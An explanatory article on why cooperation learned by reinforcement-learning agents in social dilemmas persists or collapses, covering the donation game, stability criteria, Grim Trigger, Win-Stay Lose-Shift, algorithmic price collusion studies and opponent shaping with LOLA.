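# What makes learned cooperation stable in multi-agent training

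## Social dilemmas, training loops and three meanings of stability

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents in a shared environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. In some settings the agents' interests coincide, as on a team, and in others they are completely opposed, as in chess. Many settings fall between these extremes. All the agents would do better if they cooperated, but each can gain by not cooperating while the others do. Agents can learn to cooperate in these settings, but they often stop as training continues. Whether cooperation lasts depends heavily on how an agent's actions lead to changes in its own behaviour, which differs between training set-ups.

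The question has become practical now that developers run language models in large teams and build them to deal with other parties' agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists commerce, financial trading and business decisions among these dealings.

### Two games

A social dilemma is a game in which all players do better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each gains by defecting whatever the others do, or is at least tempted to defect. The donation game is one of the simplest. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b, where b is greater than c. Defecting changes neither player's payoff. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the player's own listed first.

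| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In either column, the player gains exactly 1, the cost saved, by moving from the upper row to the lower one. If both players do this, each gets 0 instead of 2.

The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which is one of a wider family of games called social dilemmas. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines the family by four payoffs: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating alone and T for defecting alone. R must exceed both P and S, and 2R must exceed T + S, so that players earn more by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. The game must also have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T above R) or fear (P above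 S). The donation game has both in equal measure. Stag Hunt has only fear, so a player who is sure the partner will cooperate has no reason to defect.

For groups, the usual model is the public goods game. Each of k members may contribute a fixed amount to a pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than k, and split equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. A contributor therefore gets back only r/k, which is less than 1, for each unit they put in. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, each player starts with 1 unit and r is 1.5. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5. If one player holds back while the other two contribute, that player ends with 2 and the contributors with 1. The public goods game is closely related to the donation game. With two members, a contribution of 4 and a factor of 1.5, each contribution returns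 3 to both members, so the contributor loses 1 and the partner gains 3, as in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

### How an agent learns from reward

An agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. In a neural network, the weights determine the policy. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, which in the donation game is the payoff in the table. Since an action can have later consequences, the agent learns from the return, which is the sum of its rewards from that moment on, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 in every round gives a return of 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + ... = 20. With γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the return is 2.

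Learning consists of updates that make actions with high returns more probable. One family of methods, policy gradients, estimates how the expected return would change if the weights changed slightly, and then moves the weights a small step in the direction of increase. The other family, to which Q-learning belongs, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in situation s. After each step it shifts the estimate part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

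Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ × the best Q in the next situation]

Here α is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another, which is called exploration. For an agent without memory that plays the same one-shot game every time, the term for the next situation drops out, and Q becomes a running average of each action's past payoffs.

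The feedback loop is the whole path from an agent's act, through partners, observers and environment, back to the agent's own update. The training signal is the reward, or the comparison of rewards, that the update comes from.

Most multi-agent experiments start from the naive learner, which maximises its own return and treats its partners as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the update rule for this learner. Agent 1's expected return, V¹(θ¹, θ²), depends on both agents' weights, but its update is θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇V¹, where δ is the step size and the gradient is over θ¹ alone. This treats θ² as constant, although agent 2 is changing it at the same time by the same rule.

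### Why the naive learner defects

Let x₁ be the agent's chance of cooperating and x₂ the partner's. The agent's expected payoff in the one-shot donation game is

b·x₂ − c·x₁, or in the running example 3x₂ − x₁.

The gradient with respect to the agent's own x₁ is −c, here −1, and x₂ does not appear in it. Against a partner that cooperates nine times in ten, an agent at x₁ = 0.5 expects 2.2 and would expect 2.3 at 0.4. Against a partner that never cooperates the same move takes it from −0.5 to −0.4. A generous partner raises the agent's reward without altering the direction of its update. (A network usually produces its probabilities through a curve that flattens near 0 and 1. This slows the slide at the ends and leaves its direction alone.)

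Suppose two naive learners start from full cooperation, scoring 2 points each, and take steps of 0.1. After one update, both cooperate with probability 0.9 and score 1.8. Each agent's own step raised its score by 0.1, but its partner's step lowered it by 0.3. After ten updates, both score zero. Each update was correct under the assumption that the partner would not change, so a better optimiser would only have reached zero sooner.

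A partner that reacts to the agent's moves could change the sign of the gradient. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) derives the condition for repeated games between the same players. Suppose the partner's probability of cooperating is higher by ρ after the agent cooperates than after it defects. An extra unit of cooperation still lowers the agent's payoff by c, but the partner's response raises it by b·ρ, so the gradient has the sign of b·ρ − c. If the partner does not react, ρ is 0 and only −c remains. In the running example, ρ has to exceed one third for the gradient to favor cooperation.

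Early experiments found learners sliding into defection. Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained Q-learners of several designs. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, a fixed strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. They had far more trouble against another learner, because its adaptation kept changing the problem, though long histories and long exploration helped. Waltman and Kaymak (2006) report in *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* that Sandholm and Crites's agents without memory always learned to defect. Two decades after the 1996 experiments, Foerster and colleagues gave naive learners exact gradients in a repeated game, where cooperation can be an equilibrium, but the pairs still ended in mutual defection with high probability.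 In one-shot play, all six recent language models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected throughout.

The deep-learning result of Leibo and colleagues is more mixed than citations of it often suggest. Their agents, each with its own deep Q-network, collected apples on a grid and could fire a beam that temporarily removed a rival. After 40 million steps of training, the agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for long, and much less aggressive where apples were plentiful. Agents with a higher discount factor also defected more readily, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when the agent can gather apples undisturbed. A higher discount factor favours whichever policy has the larger delayed reward, and in that game it was often the aggressive one.

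There is also an exception to the gradient argument. Waltman and Kaymak proved that memoryless Q-learners can settle into cooperation even though defection is the better action at every moment. Their proof sets α to 1, so that each Q value is the last payoff the action brought, and lets exploration become very rare. Once both agents happen to cooperate, each has a Q value of 2 for cooperation and still has a Q value of 0 for defection from when both were defecting, although defecting now would bring 3. If the agents explore an alternative less often the lower its Q value (the Boltzmann rule), cooperation prevails when the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is more than twice the loss from cooperating alone. For the donation game that means b > 3c. In the running example b is exactly 3c, and the pair cooperates a third of the time in the long run. If the agents instead explore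 at a rate that doesn't depend on the Q values, the same assumptions lead to defection at any payoffs. The gradient argument therefore holds for learners whose estimates keep up with their partners' behavior, but it can fail when stale estimates hide the gain from defecting.

### Three meanings of stability

Suppose that two agents do cooperate at some point in training. Calling their cooperation stable can then mean three things.

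It may be *stable under continued training*, meaning that further updates on the same signal do not move the agents away from it. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a criterion that can be checked by calculation. With everyone's policy held fixed, the action each agent's policy prescribes must have a strictly higher expected discounted return than any other action, in every situation the agent can observe. When this holds, learning returns the policies to where they were after a small disturbance. The proof covers Q-learning and actor–critic methods, in which a learned value estimate guides a separate policy. In the one-shot donation game, only mutual defection meets this criterion.

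Cooperation may instead be *robust to exploitation*, which means that a partner cannot profit by defecting, even if it is trained to exploit the agent. The natural test is to freeze the agent and train a newcomer against it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to an agent that had learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and respond in the most profitable way. Because the frozen agent was good at responding to its partner, the newcomer learned to steer it into one-sided cooperation and took the larger share of the reward.

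Lastly, cooperation may *survive a changed signal*, meaning that it persists after the reward, partners or task used in training changes.

Tit-for-tat shows how much the first two meanings of stability can differ. In the running example, repeated with γ = 0.9, a partner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, while steady cooperation would have been worth 20, so exploitation is unprofitable. Yet Geng and colleagues find that tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for learners. If two agents play it and one defects by accident while exploring, the other retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting. For the retaliator, the sequence 3, −1, 3, −1 is worth about 11. Overlooking the slip restores mutual cooperation at once and is worth 20, so the update favours overlooking it. Repeated slips therefore move the agent towards cooperating unconditionally, and a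 defector can then take 3 from it in every round. Training has removed the retaliation that made defection unprofitable, but this doesn't affect the agents' rewards as long as both go on cooperating.

The third property can fail where the first holds. If two agents are each rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, cooperating adds b − c = 2 to that sum whatever the partner does, and training on that signal keeps both agents cooperative. When each agent's reward goes back to its own payoff, the gradient is −1 from the next update on. These agents were also never robust to exploitation, since a defector could earn 3 from them even under the shared reward.

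### Stable once reached, and reachable

All three properties concern cooperation that already exists, not whether learners will reach it from where they start. Equilibrium analysis cannot determine that either, because an infinitely repeated game has a continuum of equilibria, some cooperative and some not, and the theory does not predict which one a given learning process will find.

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners, each playing a repeated donation game against all the others and following its own payoff gradient. The cost of cooperating was half the benefit to the partner. Each learner's strategy consisted of two probabilities, initially random, of cooperating after the partner cooperated (reciprocity) and after the partner defected (forgiveness). When all learners had the same learning rate of 0.2, the population converged to unconditional defection. When the rates varied between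 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population converged to generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections, and its collective payoff came close to the maximum.

In both populations, forgiveness collapses first, and what happens next depends on how much reciprocity is left by then. With mixed learning rates, the slow learners still reciprocate, and there are enough of them that the others do better by cooperating. The game and the form of the update rule were the same in both runs. The case does not fully separate reaching cooperation from maintaining it, because mixed rates also let cooperation recover after a disturbance, which Wolfe and Plotkin prove is impossible under uniform rates.

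Learners can also keep cooperating in a state that is not an equilibrium. The cooperating pairs in Waltman and Kaymak's proof stay in such a state for long stretches only because they so rarely try the alternative. A training run that ends in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the cooperation would withstand more exploration or more up-to-date estimates.

### The parts of the loop

In the one-shot game, cooperating only lowers an agent's own payoff by 1. For cooperation to last under training, something in the training loop has to raise the payoff from cooperating by more than 1 or keep the updates from acting on that loss. This could happen at seven places in the loop.

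- The delay before consequences return. A partner's retaliation comes a round or more later, and γ decides how much of it reaches the update.
- The partners' learning. An act changes what a partner does next, and it can also change what the partner learns to do from then on.
- Observers. Third parties who see an act, or hear of it, may treat the agent accordingly when they meet it.
- Ownership of the reward. An agent may be paid for its own results, for its partners' results or for some mixture.
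- The unit of selection. Some training schemes keep and copy the best individuals, others the best groups, and a trait that loses within a group can still help the group win.
- Noise and shared weights. Agents learn from finite samples and exploratory moves, and often many of them run on one network, so that the experience of each updates all.
- Later training. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, can replace the signal under which the agent learned to cooperate.

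## Repeated interaction: when the consequences of defection return to the defector

In the one-shot donation game, a defector gains 1 and faces no later consequences. If the same two agents meet again, the partner can respond in the next round, and the effect on the defector's return is discounted by γ. This sustains cooperation only if the response lowers that return by more than 1 and training preserves the response. Tit-for-tat fails the second condition because training gradually erodes it.

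### Checking a policy situation by situation

The criterion that Geng and colleagues proved covers both requirements, because it applies to punishing actions as well as cooperative ones. Two agents that remember only the previous round can each be in one of four situations: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the agent itself defected, or both defected. A policy prescribes an action in each. The test assumes that both agents have the same policy and compares, for every situation, the discounted returns from cooperating now and from defecting now, with the policy followed afterwards in either case. The prescribed action must have the strictly higher return in all four situations.

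A strict gap leaves room for error in the Q values. If a disturbance shifts them by less than half the smallest gap, the best action in each situation stays the best, so neither agent changes its behaviour. Each agent then faces a partner that is fixed for the moment, which lets Q-learning bring the estimates back to their true values. In actor–critic methods, the probability of each inferior action shrinks at a rate proportional to its shortfall. If the prescribed action has the lower return in even one situation, Q-learning has no resting point at which the agents follow that policy.

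The table shows the test results for five policies in the running example (b = 3, c = 1) with γ = 0.9 and no exploration. Each cell gives the prescribed action, C or D, and the return from cooperating minus the return from defecting. A policy passes if this difference is positive in every C cell and negative in every D cell.

| Policy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
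|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | D, −1 | D, −1 | D, −1 | D, −1 |
| **Always cooperate** | C, −1 | C, −1 | C, −1 | C, −1 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | C, +8.9 | D, +8.9 | C, +8.9 | D, +8.9 |
| **Grim Trigger** | C, +17 | D, −1 | D, −1 | D, −1 |
| **Win-Stay Lose-Shift** | C, +0.8 | D, −2.8 | D, −2.8 | C, +0.8 |

Always defecting passes at any γ, so repetition never removes the bad outcome. It only adds better ones beside it.

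### Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift

Grim Trigger cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects in every other situation. Once anyone defects, both agents therefore defect from then on. An agent that keeps cooperating earns b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ). An agent that defects earns b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation has the higher return when

(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b.

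In the running example, γ must exceed one third. Agents also have no incentive to abandon the punishment, because cooperating once while the partner is defecting lowers an agent's payoff by c, which is 1 here, and doesn't restore mutual cooperation.

Win-Stay Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things. Suppose one agent defects while both are cooperating. Their actions now differ, so both defect in the next round. That makes their actions match again, and in the round after that both cooperate. The defector has gained c in the first round (3 instead of 2) and lost b − c in the second (0 instead of 2), and from the third round on everything is as before. Cooperation therefore has the higher return when

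γ(b − c) > c, or γ > c/(b − c).

In the running example, γ must exceed one half. This threshold is higher than Grim Trigger's because a defector loses only one round of cooperation. Because γ is below 1, b must also be more than twice c. If b is smaller, Grim Trigger is the only cooperative policy of this kind that can pass.

With γ = 0.9, Win-Stay Lose-Shift gives agents only a small incentive to keep cooperating: cooperating is worth 20 and defecting once is worth 19.2. The incentive to punish is stronger. After a round in which only one agent defected, defecting brings both agents back to cooperation a round sooner than cooperating would, and is worth 2.8 more. A self-interested agent therefore takes part in the punishment even when it is the one being punished.

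Win-Stay Lose-Shift is also robust to exploitation in a limited sense. A partner that always defects earns 3 only every second round, because the policy returns to cooperation after each mutual defection. With γ = 0.9, the partner's discounted return is about 15.8, compared with 20 from cooperating, so a partner trained on its own reward has no reason to always defect. A partner that defects regardless of reward still makes the agent lose 1 every other round, as long as the agent's policy stays fixed.

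### Why training removes tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat fails the test because the four gaps in its row are identical. Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by c now and raises it by b one round later, whatever happened before. If γ exceeds c/b, cooperating is always better, so the agent learns to stop retaliating. If γ is below c/b, defecting is always better, so the agent learns to stop cooperating.

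*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) identifies the same three strategies for Q-learners that remember one round. When both players follow the same policy, learning can settle only on always defecting, Grim Trigger or Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

The result depends on what the agents learn. In another simulation, Geng and colleagues let a population choose among 100 complete strategies, each defined by its probabilities of cooperating after the partner cooperated and after the partner defected. Starting from random choice, the population moved first to near-constant defection, then to tit-for-tat, then to a generous version that forgave about a quarter of defections. It then kept cycling among generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that reverses the partner's last move, while cooperation stayed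 close to 100 per cent. The situation-by-situation criterion would not have predicted that cooperation would persist while training kept changing the policies, because it tests whether a particular policy stays the same.

### What accidents do to an unforgiving policy

Exploration makes agents defect by accident, and Grim Trigger then does much worse than you would expect from its row in the table. If each agent picks a random action 1 per cent of the time, it departs from its policy in 0.5 per cent of rounds. Two Grim Trigger agents then cooperate for about 100 rounds before one defects by accident. After that, both defect until they both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 40,000 rounds on average, so they cooperate in about 0.25 per cent of rounds overall. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift agents lose about two rounds of cooperation to each accidental defection, so they cooperate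 in roughly 98 per cent of rounds.

Grim Trigger still passes the stability test in this example because the updates do not move the agents away from it. However, the agents spend nearly all their time in its punishment phase, so a policy can be stable under continued training and still produce almost no cooperation.

Grim Trigger also becomes unstable at very high discount factors, even though patience usually helps cooperation. An agent that cooperates during the punishment phase loses 1 point, but there is a 0.5 per cent chance that its partner errs at the same moment, which restores mutual cooperation. At γ = 0.995, restored cooperation is worth almost 200 points, so the expected gain roughly equals the loss. Above that value, cooperating during the punishment phase becomes the better action, and learning erodes the threat that sustained cooperation.

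Win-Stay Lose-Shift tolerates much more exploration. In the running example with γ = 0.9, it remains stable as long as agents act at random less than about 20 per cent of the time, according to Geng and colleagues' formula. In their simulations of the repeated game (b = 5, c = 1, γ = 0.999), agents that began by always defecting learned Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

### From constant defection to Win-Stay Lose-Shift

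The stability of cooperation does not explain how learners reach it, since a single agent that starts cooperating with a defector loses 1. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners in self-play can move from defection to cooperation. In their proof, one table of Q-values controls both players, and each player sees the previous round from its own side. Exploration is zero at first, and the initial policy is to defect in every state.

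1. Both players defect round after round and earn 0. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards 0. The estimate for cooperating in that situation started somewhat higher and has not changed, because nobody has tried it. Eventually it is the larger of the two, and since both players use the same table, they switch to cooperation in the same round.
2. The players now alternate. They cooperate after mutual defection and defect after mutual cooperation, earning 2, 0, 2, 0. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards the value of this alternation, about 9.5 in the running example with γ = 0.9. If the untested estimate for cooperating in that situation is higher, the players switch again.
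3. Both now cooperate after mutual cooperation. Each round brings 2, the estimate climbs towards 20, and nothing prompts another change. The policy is Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

The initial estimates have to fall within certain ranges, which in this example are 0 to about 9.5 for cooperating after mutual defection and about 9.5 to 20 for cooperating after mutual cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues extended the proof to learners that explore. These learners move away from defection with high probability if exploration and the learning rate are small enough. In their experiments, which used other payoffs and γ = 0.6, no run reached cooperation once the exploration rate was 0.2. A small neural network that had first learned to defect by training against a random partner also arrived at Win-Stay Lose-Shift after about 6,000 iterations of self-play.

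This result depends heavily on self-play. The players share a table, so a change to it changes both of them at once, and neither ever has to cooperate alone. Bertrand and colleagues name this reliance on self-play as the main limitation of their proof. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which separate learners kept switching between strategies but played Win-Stay Lose-Shift most of the time.

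### Short episodes and known final rounds

All these conditions assume that another round may always follow. Suppose instead that an episode has ten rounds and the agents can observe the round number. In round ten no response can follow, so defecting is better by c, and both agents learn to defect there whatever happened earlier. What they do in round nine then has no effect on round ten, so defecting is better in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so only constant defection passes the test. Bertrand and colleagues accordingly treat a game that is endless or ends at random as essential to the cooperative equilibria.

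Random endings lower the effective discount factor without causing this collapse. If an episode ends with probability h after each round, a reward one round later is discounted by γ(1 − h). With γ = 0.9 and a 20 per cent chance of ending, the effective discount factor is 0.72, which is high enough to sustain both cooperative policies in the running example. With a 50 per cent chance, it is 0.45, which is high enough for Grim Trigger but too low for Win-Stay Lose-Shift.

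Hiding the round number in a fixed-length episode has a similar effect. An agent that cannot tell the last round from the others cannot learn to defect only there, so its estimates average over all rounds. If an agent defects once against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, in a random round of a ten-round episode, it always gains 1. Nine times in ten it then loses 2 in the next round, an expected loss of 1.62 after discounting. In a two-round episode the expected loss is only 0.9, which is less than the gain. Training with short episodes can therefore teach defection to agents that will later meet the same partners many times, because the updates reflect only consequences that occur before the episode ends.

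To retaliate against defection, an agent must also be able to observe and remember it. For a language model, this memory is whatever record of past play its context contains. When partners rarely meet twice, observers can tell an agent's future partners how it has behaved. Cooperation can then be stable under a similar condition on γ, which also depends on how often agents see their partners' reputations.

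### When the environment carries the consequences

Defection can harm the defector by degrading a shared environment, as well as by provoking a partner's retaliation. Overfishing, for example, depletes the stock for everyone, including the fisher who took too much. Geng and colleagues model this feedback with a two-state donation game. Cooperation gives the partner a benefit of b_A in the productive state A and a smaller benefit, b_B, in the degraded state B. The next round is in A if both agents cooperate and in B if either defects. The agents observe the state but nothing about each other's past.

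Two cooperative policies can be stable. Under the first, agents cooperate in A and defect in B. One defection then ends cooperation for good, as with Grim Trigger, so the condition has the same form, γ > c/b_A. Under the second, agents cooperate in both states. A defector gains c immediately but receives b_B instead of b_A in the next round, when both agents' cooperation restores state A. The condition is therefore γ(b_A − b_B) > c, or γ > c/(b_A − b_B). With b_A = 3, b_B = 1.5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.33 for the first policy and 0.67 for the second.

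The second policy is unconditional cooperation, which can never be stable in the ordinary repeated game because it gives the partner no reason to cooperate. In this game, the partner has a reason: defection degrades the state. Training cannot remove this reason because it is part of the environment. With γ = 0.9, a partner that always defects earns 3 in the first round and 1.5 in each later round, for a discounted total of 16.5, while a partner that cooperates earns 20. Defection is therefore unprofitable even though nobody retaliates. An unconditional cooperator still loses 1 in every round with a partner that defects regardless of profit.

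As in the repeated game, accidental defections hurt the unforgiving policy. In simulations with b_A = 5 and b_B = 2, agents that started out defecting consistently learned to cooperate in both states instead.

### How group size weakens the feedback

The same idea extends to public goods games. Let contributions, each costing c, have a multiplication factor of r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded state. The game moves from A to B with a probability equal to the fraction of members who defect, and returns to A only if everyone cooperates. Geng and colleagues find that cooperation in both states is stable in groups of k members if

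k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the proviso holds (1.35) and the limit is 4.35, so the largest possible group has four members.

The limit comes from the incentives of a single defector in state A. If c is 1, a defector in a group of four keeps 1 but forgoes the 3/4 it would have received back from its contribution, a gain of 0.25. Defecting also adds a one-in-four chance of a degraded round, which would lower its payoff by 1.5. After discounting, the expected loss is about 0.34, so contributing is better. In a group of five, the gain rises to 0.4 and the expected loss falls to 0.27, so defecting is better. A larger group returns less of each contribution to the contributor and makes each defection less likely to trigger a degraded round.

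With r_A = 3, the environmental feedback raises the largest group that can sustain cooperation by only one member, because in a group of three each agent already gets back all it contributes in state A. Making the agents more patient would not help much either, since the limit on group size approaches 4.5 as γ approaches 1.

The unforgiving policy, which stops cooperating once the environment has degraded, has a much higher limit: k < r_A + γ(r_A − 1)/(1 − γ), or 21 in this example. In theory it can sustain cooperation in groups of up to 20, because degradation ends cooperation permanently. In practice, recovery would require every member to cooperate by accident in the same round. If each does so 0.5 per cent of the time, even a group of four would take more than a billion rounds to recover, on average. Recovery is even less likely in the larger groups that this policy can sustain in equilibrium.

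### Learned price collusion

The best-studied case of cooperation learned from individual rewards is price collusion, which regulators want to prevent because customers pay more. Two competing firms face a social dilemma when they set prices. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learners set prices in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, saw both prices from the previous period and received only its own firm's profit as reward. The algorithms could not communicate and were not instructed to collude. Across a wide grid of learning and exploration rates, they eventually earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competitive firms. Learning typically took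 hundreds of thousands of periods.

To find out what sustained the prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to undercut its rival for a single period, then let both continue. The rival cut its price in response, and so did the algorithm that had deviated. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The response made the deviation unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. This pattern resembles Win-Stay Lose-Shift, in which joint punishment is followed by a return to cooperation. Grim Trigger never appeared, which they attribute to its weakness under exploration.

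The pattern also changed with patience and group size roughly as theory predicts. In this market, an agent needs a discount factor of about 0.4 for Grim Trigger to support full collusion. At 0.35, the extra profit fell to 16 per cent, close to the 12 per cent that the coarse price grid could produce by itself. The extra profit also fell from 85 per cent to 64 per cent with three firms and to 56 per cent with four.

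### The objection from poor exploration

High prices can also arise because the algorithms have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that seemingly collusive outcomes could come from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices even among algorithms that had no memory or maximized only current profit. Algorithms without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, and future punishment does not deter algorithms that maximize only current profit.

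*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of exploring prices. Optimistic algorithms started with very high estimates of every price's value and tried each price until its estimate fell. Random explorers started with neutral estimates and chose prices at random, less often as training went on. The unit cost was 1 and the monopoly price 2. Without memory, the random explorers settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic algorithms stayed well above it. With memory but almost no weight on future profit, the optimistic algorithms still charged high prices and the random explorers did not. The random explorers' prices rose only when they had both memory and patience. They then earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit and punished deviations.

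This is good evidence that retaliation, and not just missed opportunity, can keep prices high. It also gives a test for any population of cooperating agents, which is to retrain them without memory or without concern for the future and see whether they still cooperate. If they do, retaliation was not sustaining their cooperation.

The proof by Bertrand and colleagues complicates the division between optimistic and random exploration. It relies on suitably high initial estimates, but the learners end up playing Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which is a true equilibrium. Optimism can therefore lead learners to a policy that remains stable for other reasons.

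The dispute continues, with Lambin arguing that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and that even the apparent punishments are spurious. The 2020 results from Calvano and colleagues leave some room for doubt. In the experiment they examined most closely, both algorithms played exact best responses along their usual path of prices in only half the sessions, although the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 per cent. Both very rarely played best responses across all 225 possible price histories. Most of these arrangements would therefore fail Geng and colleagues' criterion for stability, which requires the best action in every situation. The algorithms' policies stopped changing only when exploration had nearly ended, so the final policies had faced few of the exploratory moves that might have disrupted them.

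More exploration removes collusion in some settings. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2025 survey, describes work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude. But firms might not choose to explore that much. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) analyses owners who each pick an exploration rate for their Q-learner before the algorithms play a social dilemma. In every equilibrium, both owners earn more than they would under one-shot competition, although in simulations they tend to choose more exploration than would maximise their joint profit.

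### Exploitation, new partners and real markets

Calvano and colleagues concluded that any opponent, however clever, could gain very little by exploiting their trained algorithms, because the existing rival already earned nearly the maximum possible against them. In *Collusion by mistake*, Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report simulations in which some more sophisticated algorithms exploited seemingly collusive ones. The two findings are compatible if the exploited algorithms kept prices high by mistake and had no effective way to punish defection, but researchers would have to check this for each algorithm.

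A change of partner is a harder test. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) cites work by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which collusion gave way to competitive pricing when the algorithms met opponents from outside their training. The 2020 experiment makes this plausible, because each pair's prices and pattern of punishment depended on that pair's history. Each algorithm had learned how to respond to a price cut from one partner, and a new partner may treat the same response as a defection.

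Evidence from real markets is suggestive. Bertrand and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and co-authors, which found that algorithmic pricing raised margins only where several competitors used it. Calvano and colleagues noted in 2023 that such studies usually cannot identify the mechanism behind the high prices. The 2025 survey also found little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing. Slow learning may be less of an obstacle than it first seemed. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms reached collusive prices much faster, with each playing a best response to the other, though only in a subset of runs.

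## Partners that learn: opponent shaping and mixed training pools

Repetition makes cooperative policies possible, but pairs of naive learners seldom find them. The pairs that Foerster and colleagues trained ended up defecting with a discount factor of 0.96, although Grim Trigger can sustain cooperation with a discount factor of only 0.5 at the payoffs they used.

Agents learn to defect partly because of how they are initialized. A partner with random weights cooperates about as often after a defection as after cooperation, so its reaction ρ, which could make cooperation worthwhile, is close to zero. Both agents' gradients then point towards defection, and both rarely cooperate by the time either might have learned to reciprocate.

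Naive learners also ignore that their acts, besides influencing the partner's next move, become part of the data from which the partner learns. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, trace this omission to the way learners credit acts with later rewards. A naive learner counts rewards only up to the end of the current game. Its partner updates between games, so the learner never counts the consequences of that update, which can be large. If the partner averages its update over 100 parallel games, one act shifts the update only about a hundredth as much as it would with a single game, but the changed policy then plays all 100 games of the next batch.

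### LOLA: allowing for the partner's next update

Opponent shaping is learning that takes account of how one's own acts change what the partner learns. It began with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), the method that Foerster and colleagues proposed in 2017. A LOLA agent predicts the update that a naive partner would make next, and improves its own return as it will be after that update. This adds one term to the naive rule:

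θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients over the agent's and the partner's weights, and η is the partner's step size. The factor ∇₂V¹ measures how the agent's return depends on the partner's weights. The factor ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in the agent's weights would alter the direction in which the partner learns.

To see what the extra term does, suppose the partner cooperates in a fraction x of rounds, and the agent cooperates with probability q after the partner defects and q + ρ after the partner cooperates. Over a long game with b = 3 and c = 1, the agent earns 3x − (q + ρx) per round and the partner earns 3(q + ρx) − x.

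The naive gradient for the agent's reciprocity, ρ, is −x, because the agent loses 1 each time it returns cooperation. But the partner's gradient is 3ρ − 1, which rises by 3 for each unit of ρ, and the agent gains 3 − ρ for each unit of x. The LOLA term is therefore 3(3 − ρ)η. When ρ = 0 and x = 0.5, this term is 9η and outweighs the naive gradient if η exceeds about 0.06, so ρ rises. The partner's gradient does not contain q, the agent's unconditional cooperation, so the LOLA term for q is zero and q falls. Together, these changes lead to tit-for-tat.

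Foerster and colleagues' results are consistent with this. In their game, each player scored −1 per round if both always cooperated and −2 if both always defected. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, while pairs of naive agents averaged −1.98 and played it 21 per cent of the time. When LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and played tit-for-tat 66 per cent of the time.

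Opponent shaping still needs repeated play to produce cooperation. In the one-shot donation game, the partner's gradient is −1 whatever the agent does, so LOLA's shaping term is zero and the agent defects as it would without shaping.

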